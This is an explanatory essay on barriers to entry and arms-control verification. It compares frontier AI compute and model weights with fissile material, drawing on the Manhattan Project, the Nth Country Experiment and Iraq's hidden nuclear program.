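# Barriers to entry in advanced AI and the verification of arms control

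## What barriers to entry are and how verification depends on them

A barrier to entry is the money, skill or scarce input that a newcomer must have before it can build a given system. Barriers matter to arms control because they determine how many states can build a weapon and how much an outsider can see when one of them tries. Arms control also depends on verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. No state can make one without fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which takes large plants to produce and which inspectors can measure.

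Artificial intelligence also has barriers to entry. Only a few companies can build a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Researchers have begun to ask whether the things that keep newcomers out could also give inspectors something to check. The trouble is that a model that is very expensive to build can be copied almost for free.

### What it takes to build a model

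A developer needs expertise, data, algorithms and computing power. Expertise is the ability to design a model and keep a long computation from going wrong. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and not from written instructions. Data is the text, code, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure that trains it. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips, and the largest models need thousands of them running for weeks.

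Compute is much easier to restrict than data, algorithms or finished models, which all travel as files or ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large clusters of chips draw so much electricity that outsiders can detect them. A seller can withhold a chip from a buyer. Anyone can express computing power as a number, report it and check it. A handful of firms dominate the main steps of chip production.

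The barrier to entry no longer holds once others obtain a finished model's weights, because they can run the model without repeating the training. Weights are the enormous set of numbers that chips adjust during a training run, the computation that produces a model from data, until the model performs well. Using the finished model is called inference, and each use takes far less compute than the training did. Some developers let anyone download the file of weights, which makes theirs an open-weight model, and a thief can steal the file.

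*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives examples of how quickly AI capabilities spread. Meta tried to limit access to its language model LLaMA, but someone leaked it on the message board 4chan. Open equivalents of OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 and image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. Lamberth and Scharre concluded that control over chips works best at the training stage and loses most of its force afterwards. Some control remains because serving a model to millions of people still takes large data centers. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, whereas someone who steals a nuclear bomb design still needs the fissile material.

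### From an agreed limit to a judgment

Verification starts with a limit clear enough that everyone can tell when a party has broken it. States have not always set such limits. Lamberth and Scharre recount that the rules in force before the First World War banned poison gas only when it was released by projectiles, so German troops technically complied when they released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. A treaty that simply banned "AI" would fare worse, because nobody agrees on what counts as AI.

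Each party then declares what it has. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, checks that declarations are correct and complete, meaning that what a state has declared is true and that it has declared everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies both terms to AI. An inspector can test correctness by going to a listed site and counting, but to test completeness, someone has to look for sites that are on no list. The lists can be long. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and states have declared 97 chemical weapons production plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

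Monitoring covers the time between visits. A state can do some of it alone, with its own satellites, sensors and spies, which diplomats call national technical means. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements for much of the Cold War, and those that the superpowers reached in the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. Other monitoring needs the host's consent. Under START I, a treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, each side kept inspectors at some of the other's facilities around the clock. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing dual-use technologies* that these inspectors had to check every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. The size of missiles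 made this easier, because the inspectors could let through anything too small to contain one.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the IAEA combines material accountancy, which tracks declared nuclear material through each facility, with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives members the right to call for a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, which the host may not refuse. This right is useful only if members are willing to invoke it, and none had done so when *Verifying International Agreements on AI* appeared.

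Then somebody has to judge the evidence, which is rarely conclusive. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's board, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone. How much doubt to tolerate is a political decision. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, according to an essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

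Evidence of a violation helps only if it arrives while the other side can still respond, so verifiers can take longer when a weapon is slow to build. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that battleships took years to build, which left plenty of time to spot a new one. Software may leave no such time, because a state could update its code the day after the inspectors go home.

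### Why scarcity and bulk matter

A high barrier helps a verifier in two ways. If a weapon depends on a scarce and bulky input, inspectors can count it, and fewer states need to agree because few can obtain it. Lamberth and Scharre treat the number of parties as a separate condition of success, arguing that Cold War arms control was easier because two superpowers could settle most of it between them. They add that limits on chips could still work despite some smuggling, since a developer needs a great many chips in one place for a violation to matter.

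Arms control is harder when a technology lacks either bulk or scarcity. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never managed to limit aircraft. Aircraft were bulky but not scarce, because civilian factories could switch to military production at short notice. The United States ruled out direct limits because nobody could verify the line between civilian and military industry. Very few organisations can produce the weights of a frontier model, but the weights fit on a set of hard drives and stop being scarce once they leak.

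An inspector who counts chips learns how large a model a state could train, but not what the model will do. Nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance.

### When access endangers the inspected state

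Suppose the input is countable and the parties are few. Why, even then, do most attempts at arms control fail? Coe and Vaynman put the blame on a transparency-security trade-off: access good enough to prove that a state is complying may also show a rival how to attack it. They set this out in a model of two states, one of which may arm in secret while the other watches. The would-be cheat keeps to the deal if

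δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and G is what the state gains from the new weapon, compared with what it would have after being caught and punished. The left side is what the state risks by cheating. S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. The state loses that reward if the effort succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ, and the state loses the reward in that case too. The factor δ discounts the future.

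Barriers to entry affect λ and k. A technology that is slow and costly to acquire makes cheating less attractive, so weaker monitoring is enough. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a state with advanced nuclear skills needs closer monitoring than a beginner because its secret effort would probably succeed sooner. By the same logic, a cap of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, since a few hidden warheads matter more when the permitted number is zero.

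If satellites and spies make τ high enough, the two states don't need inspectors. Otherwise, the inspected state has to let inspectors in, and every increase in τ may also improve its rival's prospects in a war. A deal therefore requires a minimum level of access, but access above some maximum is unsafe for the inspected state. A deal exists only when the minimum is below the maximum. If there were no maximum, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of any breach at once and be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

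Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that both protected his life and concealed his weapons programs. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. So Iraq obstructed the visits, the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the 2003 invasion followed, although Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off between transparency and security, which is more than any historical case can prove. Other scholars doubt that inspections could ever have shown that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group settled the question when it searched the country after the invasion.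 But the group had the backing of an occupying army, and no government would voluntarily grant that kind of access.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections to lower the risk. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. The final arrangement gave inspectors much narrower access. A sensor at a production plant could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the details of the permitted ones.

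### Telling military from civilian use

Nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that the severity of the trade-off depends on how easily an observer can tell the two apart and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A verifier needs more access when the two look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

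| | Few uses | Uses everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Inspection risks secrets, but observation from outside often suffices: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need inspections and can tolerate them: nuclear fuel plants | A "dead zone" for agreements: drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953 |

Long-range missiles show how a technology can move from one category to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space program and its long-range missiles, so an American photograph of a rocket on a pad did not show what the rocket was for. Washington asked for inspections, Moscow refused, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed. By the end of the decade the missiles were going into underground silos at isolated sites, while the space rockets had grown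 larger and stayed at well-known launch centres. The SALT agreements of the 1970s needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. In another paper, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart, and they cite American intelligence estimates from 1962 and 1971 that fit this reading. The explanations are compatible, because verification required both satellites that could photograph the rockets and visible differences between the two kinds.

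Biotechnology has no equivalent of a missile silo, which inspectors can recognise as part of a weapons system. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, as the War on the Rocks essay notes, and the plant around it may hold valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but has no formal means of verification. When negotiators tried to add one in the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets. Disputes over biodefence and export controls also contributed to the failure, so the nature of the technology was not the only cause. Defectors exposed a secret weapons program that the Soviet Union had run while party to the convention.

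Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone because military and civilian systems look the same from outside, the differences lie deep in the code, and states will not open code to inspection when so many of their other systems share it. They suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess, but admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done. They have less evidence for this forecast than for the rest of the paper, because the twenty-four technologies they studied are all weapons or weapon platforms. Their selection rules exclude components and enabling technologies, which is mostly what AI is. They are also thinking of algorithms, whereas a cluster of chips that trains a frontier model is an industrial installation with power lines and cooling. In that respect it is more like a silo. But the same cluster may serve commercial products,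 intelligence analysts and the armed forces, which makes it more like a fermenter.

### Conditions for limits on military AI

Even if a limit can be verified, states have to want it. Lamberth and Scharre weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and danger to stability. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons because they are less useful. Many armed forces now regard AI as decisive, which makes restraint less likely even if inspectors could verify compliance.

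According to Lamberth and Scharre, four things make an arms limit feasible when states want one: clear terms, the ability to comply, the ability to verify and a small number of necessary parties. Compliance can be difficult even for states that intend it. Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but in August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake, and the restraint ended within weeks. Fear of retaliation in kind had sustained it, and Lamberth and Scharre think such fear generally matters more than a treaty's legal status.

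AI does badly on most of these conditions. It is a general-purpose technology like electricity, its military uses are still taking shape, and a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one. Lamberth and Scharre therefore reject a general ban as unworkable and consider four ways to verify something narrower:

- Inspectors could examine the software itself, though they would need continuous monitoring, or code fixed permanently in hardware, to catch later changes.
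- A treaty could limit features that anyone can see, such as size or payload, and ignore the software.
- States could agree on how autonomous systems behave, for instance how an uncrewed vessel acts near other ships, where rivals can observe the behaviour.
- Governments could restrict the chips.

They see the most promise in the chips, because the barrier there is highest and was still rising when they wrote. They also recognize that it could weaken, since better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to match an earlier result, and a leaked model removes the need to train one at all.

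The same questions therefore apply to a uranium plant, a training run and a drone. What does a newcomer need that is hard to get, and how fast is that changing? Can an outsider count it and find any that was not declared? Would a breach be detected early enough for the other parties to respond? What else would inspectors learn during an inspection?

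## Materials and knowledge in the Manhattan Project and the Nth Country Experiment

The Manhattan Project, an American program with British and Canadian partners, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its accounts show how much of the cost of a first nuclear weapon went to making the material and how much went to designing the bomb. Twenty years later, an American weapons laboratory tested the design step alone by asking a few young physicists to design a bomb from published sources.

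### What the money bought

Franklin Roosevelt first approved the project in October 1941, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. The first test took place on 16 July 1945. The work took less than four years, with only about three at full scale. The project employed some 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which compares the project's plant, payroll and labor force to those of the American automobile industry. Turnover was high, and the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total number of workers at well over 600,000, from janitors to physicists.

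By the end of 1945 the government had spent $1.89 billion, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. The breakdown below comes from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, and the shares are calculated from its figures.

| Site or purpose | Million dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mostly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
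| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that produced fissile material, accounted for 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, about 21 times as much as Los Alamos. This split between production and design is slightly rough, because Oak Ridge included a research laboratory and Los Alamos purified plutonium as well as designing weapons. Even if all the spending listed as research had gone to design, design would account for less than 8 percent of the total.

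A later state would not have to spend as much. The Americans were in a hurry and did not know which enrichment method would work, so they built three kinds of plant at Oak Ridge. Two of these each accounted for more than a quarter of the project's cost. Even so, a great power at war could afford the bomb. Brookings estimates that by August 1945 the project had cost less than a third of what the United States spent on tanks.

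Even with ample funding, the project produced bomb material slowly. By August 1945 it had built four nuclear devices, including the one tested in July. According to Dennis, the United States would not have had enough enriched uranium for a second Hiroshima-type bomb until January 1946.

### Three physicists and a library

During the 1950s, American intelligence analysts asked which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. France became the fourth with its first test in 1960, and analysts began to speak of an "Nth country", meaning any of an unknown number still to come. In 1963 John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

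The following spring, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, whose history is documented in declassified papers (National Security Archive, 2025). The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a permanent job at the laboratory in 1966. None of them had worked on nuclear weapons, and they had little or no experience in nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). Their task was to produce a credible design for a weapon that would "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations," according to the project report, as quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

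The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask for unclassified technical help. They could also have the laboratory run calculations on its computers, as Fulton noted in *Briefing on Nth Country Study* (1967), a State Department memo. They held security clearances but were not allowed to consult secret documents. They needed the clearances for their own work, because American law treats weapon-design information as secret from the moment it is created.

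An informal committee supervised the physicists, who could communicate with it only in writing. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that a raised eyebrow or a surprised look might have given something away. The isolation may not have been perfect. The report has a section on possible leaks that the physicists noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature, but government reviewers removed the details before releasing it.

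The laboratory had planned on one year. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished its draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. The physicists had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly for the intellectual challenge, and could have finished much sooner with the easier one. Two reviewers of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

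Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing the CIA, the State Department, Los Alamos and other agencies. No one told them whether they had succeeded until they had given their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson later recalled Frank saying that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The designers thought their bomb was credible without a real test, but did not think they could say the same of a hydrogen bomb.

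Nobody outside the government can check this verdict, because the reviewers removed the report's conclusions on whether the design was workable, along with almost all the technical content. The public has only the official statement that the experiment succeeded and what the participants later told journalists.

The participants were also less ordinary than the story suggests. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had a large technical library and computers that a small country in 1964 might have struggled to match. Unlike the wartime scientists, they also knew that a bomb was possible and had two more decades of published research to draw on.

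### What the experiment left out

The Nth Country Experiment ended with a design on paper, so the physicists did not have to obtain plutonium, make parts, assemble a bomb or get it to a target. Their design was reportedly too big for a missile, though an aircraft or a truck could have carried it.

The experiment did not include producing plutonium, but C. R. Henry estimated its cost in an appendix and called it the major expense of the Nth country's weapon. For a program that could make five to ten weapons a year, the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The hypothetical country could afford only one kind of fissile material.

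Henry's $60 million estimate is less than a sixth of what the Manhattan Project spent at Hanford, without adjusting for inflation. Part of the difference is scale, and part is that engineers in the 1960s already knew how to build such a plant. But Henry priced the plant from within the American nuclear industry, and a country without such an industry would first have had to train people and find suppliers.

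### Knowledge that stays with people

If three young physicists could design a bomb in about three years of part-time work, it's hard to see why Los Alamos needed thousands of people. Some of its founders had expected the work to be easy. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought assembling a bomb would be simple once the material was available. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, later the laboratory's director, thought three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including five secretaries, but within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

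These figures come from MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the best-known argument about why weapon-making is hard to copy. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that weapon-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions.

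In early 1943 a physicist could summarize the basic idea of the bomb for new recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. Most of the work that followed was engineering that the planners had not foreseen. In 1944 the laboratory discovered that plutonium from the reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples it had studied, and had to abandon one of its planned weapons. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling small specimens. The laboratory, which its founders had imagined as a large physics department, became an industrial organization with narrowly divided jobs.

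MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer models only approximated reality, and that people learned to judge the results by working beside experienced colleagues and taking part in tests. Dennis adds that an excellent astrophysicist needs about ten years to become a capable weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War. Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress experience. But the minority who favored a ban didn't deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computing specialists.

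MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be "uninvented". If designers retire without successors, part of their knowledge is lost, and a state that later wanted the bomb would have to reinvent much of it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes up the idea and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

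### Later programs with documents in hand

The remaining evidence comes from countries that pursued nuclear weapons after the United States. If written knowledge were enough, those with good documents should have built them easily.

| Program | Knowledge from earlier programs | Time and people |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs | Four years; many times the 70 people first requested for the design center |
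| Britain | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they helped write from memory | Five years; over 1,000 people on weapons work by 1952 |
| France | No sign of an earlier design to copy | About six years; more than 750 people in 1957, not counting plutonium production, and three times as many two years later |
| China | Shredded but legible notes left by Soviet advisers | About nine years; several hundred thousand people in the whole program |
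| Pakistan | Reportedly the full design of a tested Chinese bomb | Several years to master the design |

The Soviet physicist Yulii Khariton, who asked for the 70 people, said that Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work. The British also had Fuchs, who had been part of their team at Los Alamos, but they still could not reproduce the American bomb and changed the design. An American official said of Pakistan that having a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try."

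The years in the table do not measure the difficulty of weapon-making alone, because every country also had to produce fissile material. The Soviet Union was also rebuilding after a devastating war. Britain had less to spend on material, and its organizations were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie admits that the record cannot be used to estimate how long it takes to design a bomb.

Livermore opened in 1952 as a second American weapons laboratory, with full access to Los Alamos's written knowledge and to the national stock of fissile material. Its first two tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. The failures are good evidence that well-trained people can have both the documents and the material and still go wrong. But the Livermore designers were trying something new, so their failures are weaker evidence about a country that only wants to copy an old bomb.

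Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, along with blueprints for a bomb, but he thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb. If the reports are right, this case is the best evidence that engineering remains a barrier even after someone else has supplied both the material and the design. But governments have kept the program's history secret, so nobody can say how much of the delay was technical.

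### Whether the two findings conflict

The Nth Country Experiment and the history of later programs mostly concern different stages of developing a bomb. Dobson and Selden had to produce a design that experts would find credible, while Britain and the Soviet Union had to manufacture a bomb that worked. Drawing on two decades of published physics, Dobson and Selden needed about as few people as Oppenheimer had guessed in 1942 that the theory would require. His plans were wrong about the engineering, which was not part of the experiment.

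Frank saw no contradiction either. He told officials at the briefings that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar argument nearly thirty years later.

There is still disagreement about how hard it is to get from a drawing to a device. The Livermore physicists believed their design did not need a test, and by their later account it was detailed enough for a machine shop to build. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed would have put less faith in an untested design from people who had never built a bomb. But nearly all of them had spent their careers on advanced weapons with little margin for error, so their experience may not apply to a simple bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that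 people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. Since nobody built the Livermore design, the experiment can't settle the question.

Tacit knowledge also becomes less of an obstacle with time. During the war, teams of women at Los Alamos did arithmetic on hand-operated machines. By the 1990s, computers as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s were cheap to buy. Dennis points out that copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands", whereas now a laboratory buys a machine and learns to use it.

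Some knowledge that seems tacit is just a fact nobody has written down. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers lost a number of centrifuges before they realized that sweat from the assemblers' bare hands was unbalancing the rotors. Once they knew the cause, they could state the remedy in one short instruction.

States can also send people abroad to learn. Carrigan found that successful nuclear programs trained many of their first scientists abroad, often officially for civilian energy, and then brought them home. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads, for example, had trained at the Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Successful programs almost never recruited foreigners for important work. An inspector or an intelligence agency could in principle track people who train abroad, but a student of reactor engineering may have no military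 plans.

### The order of the barriers

For a state that starts without a nuclear industry, fissile material is the highest barrier, engineering and organization come next, and basic design is the lowest. Shares of spending, numbers of people and years of work are better than wartime dollars for comparison with another technology.

| Barrier | Manhattan Project | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | 84% of spending at the two main production sites | Estimate from the 1960s: $60 million to build, $10 million a year to run, several hundred staff |
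| Engineering and organization | 4 to 8% of spending, including basic design; about 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos | More than 1,000 people in Britain and 750 in France, growing to over 2,000; whole programs took four to nine years |
| Basic design | About six theorists, by Oppenheimer's guess in 1942 | Three person-years for a fission bomb, using open sources |

The gap between material and engineering is clearest in spending, but spending probably understates the difficulty of engineering, because a government can pay for a second plant more easily than it can find a thousand people who know how to work together on something none of them has built. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge will not stop a determined state but will make its program slower, costlier and more likely to fail early on. Other governments can use the extra time to respond.

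Producing fissile material is the most expensive part of building a bomb, and it also requires large plants and leaves material that inspectors can measure. The design work at Livermore, by contrast, occupied two or three people with a library and some computer time. Inspectors could not hope to find a team like that in a country that wanted to hide it. A whole program is much harder to conceal, although Iraq later hid more of one than inspectors expected. South Africa's program was small and covert, but Mackenzie and Spinardi write that American intelligence knew about it in reasonable detail.

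A group that obtains ready-made fissile material avoids the highest barrier and faces only the engineering. Selden, who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, worried about this after the attacks of September 2001. He thought terrorists could build a bomb if they were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources."

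## Iraq's hidden nuclear program and the spread of centrifuges

The IAEA built its inspections around fissile material, which is unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member without nuclear weapons must accept these inspections, which the agency calls safeguards. They have worked well at the sites that states declare. But in 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had spent about a decade on an undeclared weapons program. By then, centrifuges, a newer way of enriching uranium, had also made secret plants smaller and cheaper.

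### Counting in bombs

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", with an allowance for losses in manufacture. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Inspectors can use these values to compare stocks of plutonium and uranium by how many bombs each could yield. Critics say the values are too high, and that a competent designer might need only between an eighth and a half as much.

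The agency also estimates how long a state would take to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, and tries to inspect often enough to detect a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. The usual interval is one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

Between inspections, plant operators keep accounts of what enters, leaves and remains, and the state reports the totals. Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material itself. A cheat could take a lot from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise ones of a random sample. If a state has tampered with a fraction f of the containers in a large store, a random sample of n containers includes at least one of them with probability

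1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the state has tampered with one container in twenty, a sample of 45 has a 90 percent chance of including a tampered one, and a sample of 90 has a 99 percent chance. Because extra certainty requires so much work, the agency settles for a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material.

If a seal is intact and the camera recorded nobody opening the store, the last count still holds and inspectors don't have to repeat it. The IAEA reports that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. It had around 275 inspectors regularly in the field to cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Inspectors also compare each building with its declared floor plan, in case the operator has added a hidden room. They watch for dummy fuel, false records and material borrowed from another plant for the day of the visit.

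Comprehensive safeguards agreements, the standard kind under the NPT, date from the early 1970s. Baker found no case since then of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility covered by such an agreement. States that wanted a bomb built other facilities instead.

### What inspectors could see in Iraq

Iraq was an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material. Part of the secret program operated in buildings next to the ones they visited. The agreement formally covered all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country, declared or not. The IAEA could also request a special inspection of another site, but states generally expected it to have credible evidence of a violation first. It did not yet use satellite images, so it had few ways of finding such evidence on its own.

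Baker collects several explanations for why the negotiators of the standard agreement left this gap. They thought intelligence agencies would discover secret plants and report them. No government would accept inspectors who could go anywhere, and the inspectors had no good technique for finding a hidden plant. The negotiators also assumed that most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry on their own. That was reasonable around 1970, but it made the system depend on a barrier to entry that was falling.

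Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the program's value between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion and its workforce at some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, about a fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. The program focused mainly on electromagnetic separation, a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge. The article's map (Physics Today 1992) shows research at the Tuwaitha nuclear center near Baghdad, an industrial plant at Tarmiya with a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, and bomb design at Al Atheer.

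### How the program came to light

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to make a full declaration and gave inspectors far broader powers than usual. Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 listed only nuclear material it had already reported under safeguards, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which summarizes the IAEA's reports to the Council. The declaration left out the enrichment plants and the weapon design site.

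The IAEA's *Bulletin* recounts that the first team of inspectors flew from Vienna in May and found that bombs had hit every important building at Tuwaitha in the center. Before the inspectors arrived, Iraqi crews had removed most of the enrichment equipment, buried it, dug it up and moved it between sites by convoy. The second team traced it to military camps. While guards kept the inspectors waiting at the front gate of one camp, a convoy tried to leave by the back, and the inspectors photographed it. The Iraqis fired warning shots.

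In July, Iraq declared much more, but it continued to deny any work on a weapon. In September, inspectors found a large cache of documents. Iraqi officials seized most of the papers, kept them for about six hours and removed those on weapon design, but the inspectors had secured enough others to show what Al Atheer was for. Iraq admitted the site's purpose on 21 October. It still concealed much of its work on centrifuges until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, a lieutenant general with a leading role in the program, left the country.

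Intelligence agencies had missed the scale of Iraq's electromagnetic program, which the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the biggest shock of the postwar inspections. Yet inspectors found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. Davis and Kay judged that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough for a bomb, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* similarly reports that the enrichment effort was expected to yield large amounts by the mid-1990s. An American intelligence estimate leaked to newspapers had greatly overstated output, putting it at about 12 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, roughly half a significant quantity. According to *The high-stakes shell game Iraq has played*, one US official dismissed that figure as a "severe worst-case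 scenario" that lacked supporting evidence.

After the international reaction to its invasion of Kuwait, Iraq also planned a shortcut using uranium taken from a reactor under safeguards, but allied bombing happened to destroy equipment it needed. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel but could not have stopped Iraq from taking it.

By early 1994 the agency had removed all known weapon-usable material from the country, but it never claimed to have proved that nothing remained. FAS notes that finding "no indication" of banned items does not show that none exist, even after years of unannounced visits, interviews, and air and water sampling.

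### The Additional Protocol

The agency first responded by using powers it already had. Inspectors began wiping surfaces with cloths and sending the samples to laboratories, which can identify tiny particles of uranium. From 1992, the agency asked states for the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant was nearly complete.

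Inspectors needed new legal authority to gain wider access. In 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2, a set of reforms meant to test whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, the template for an agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement.

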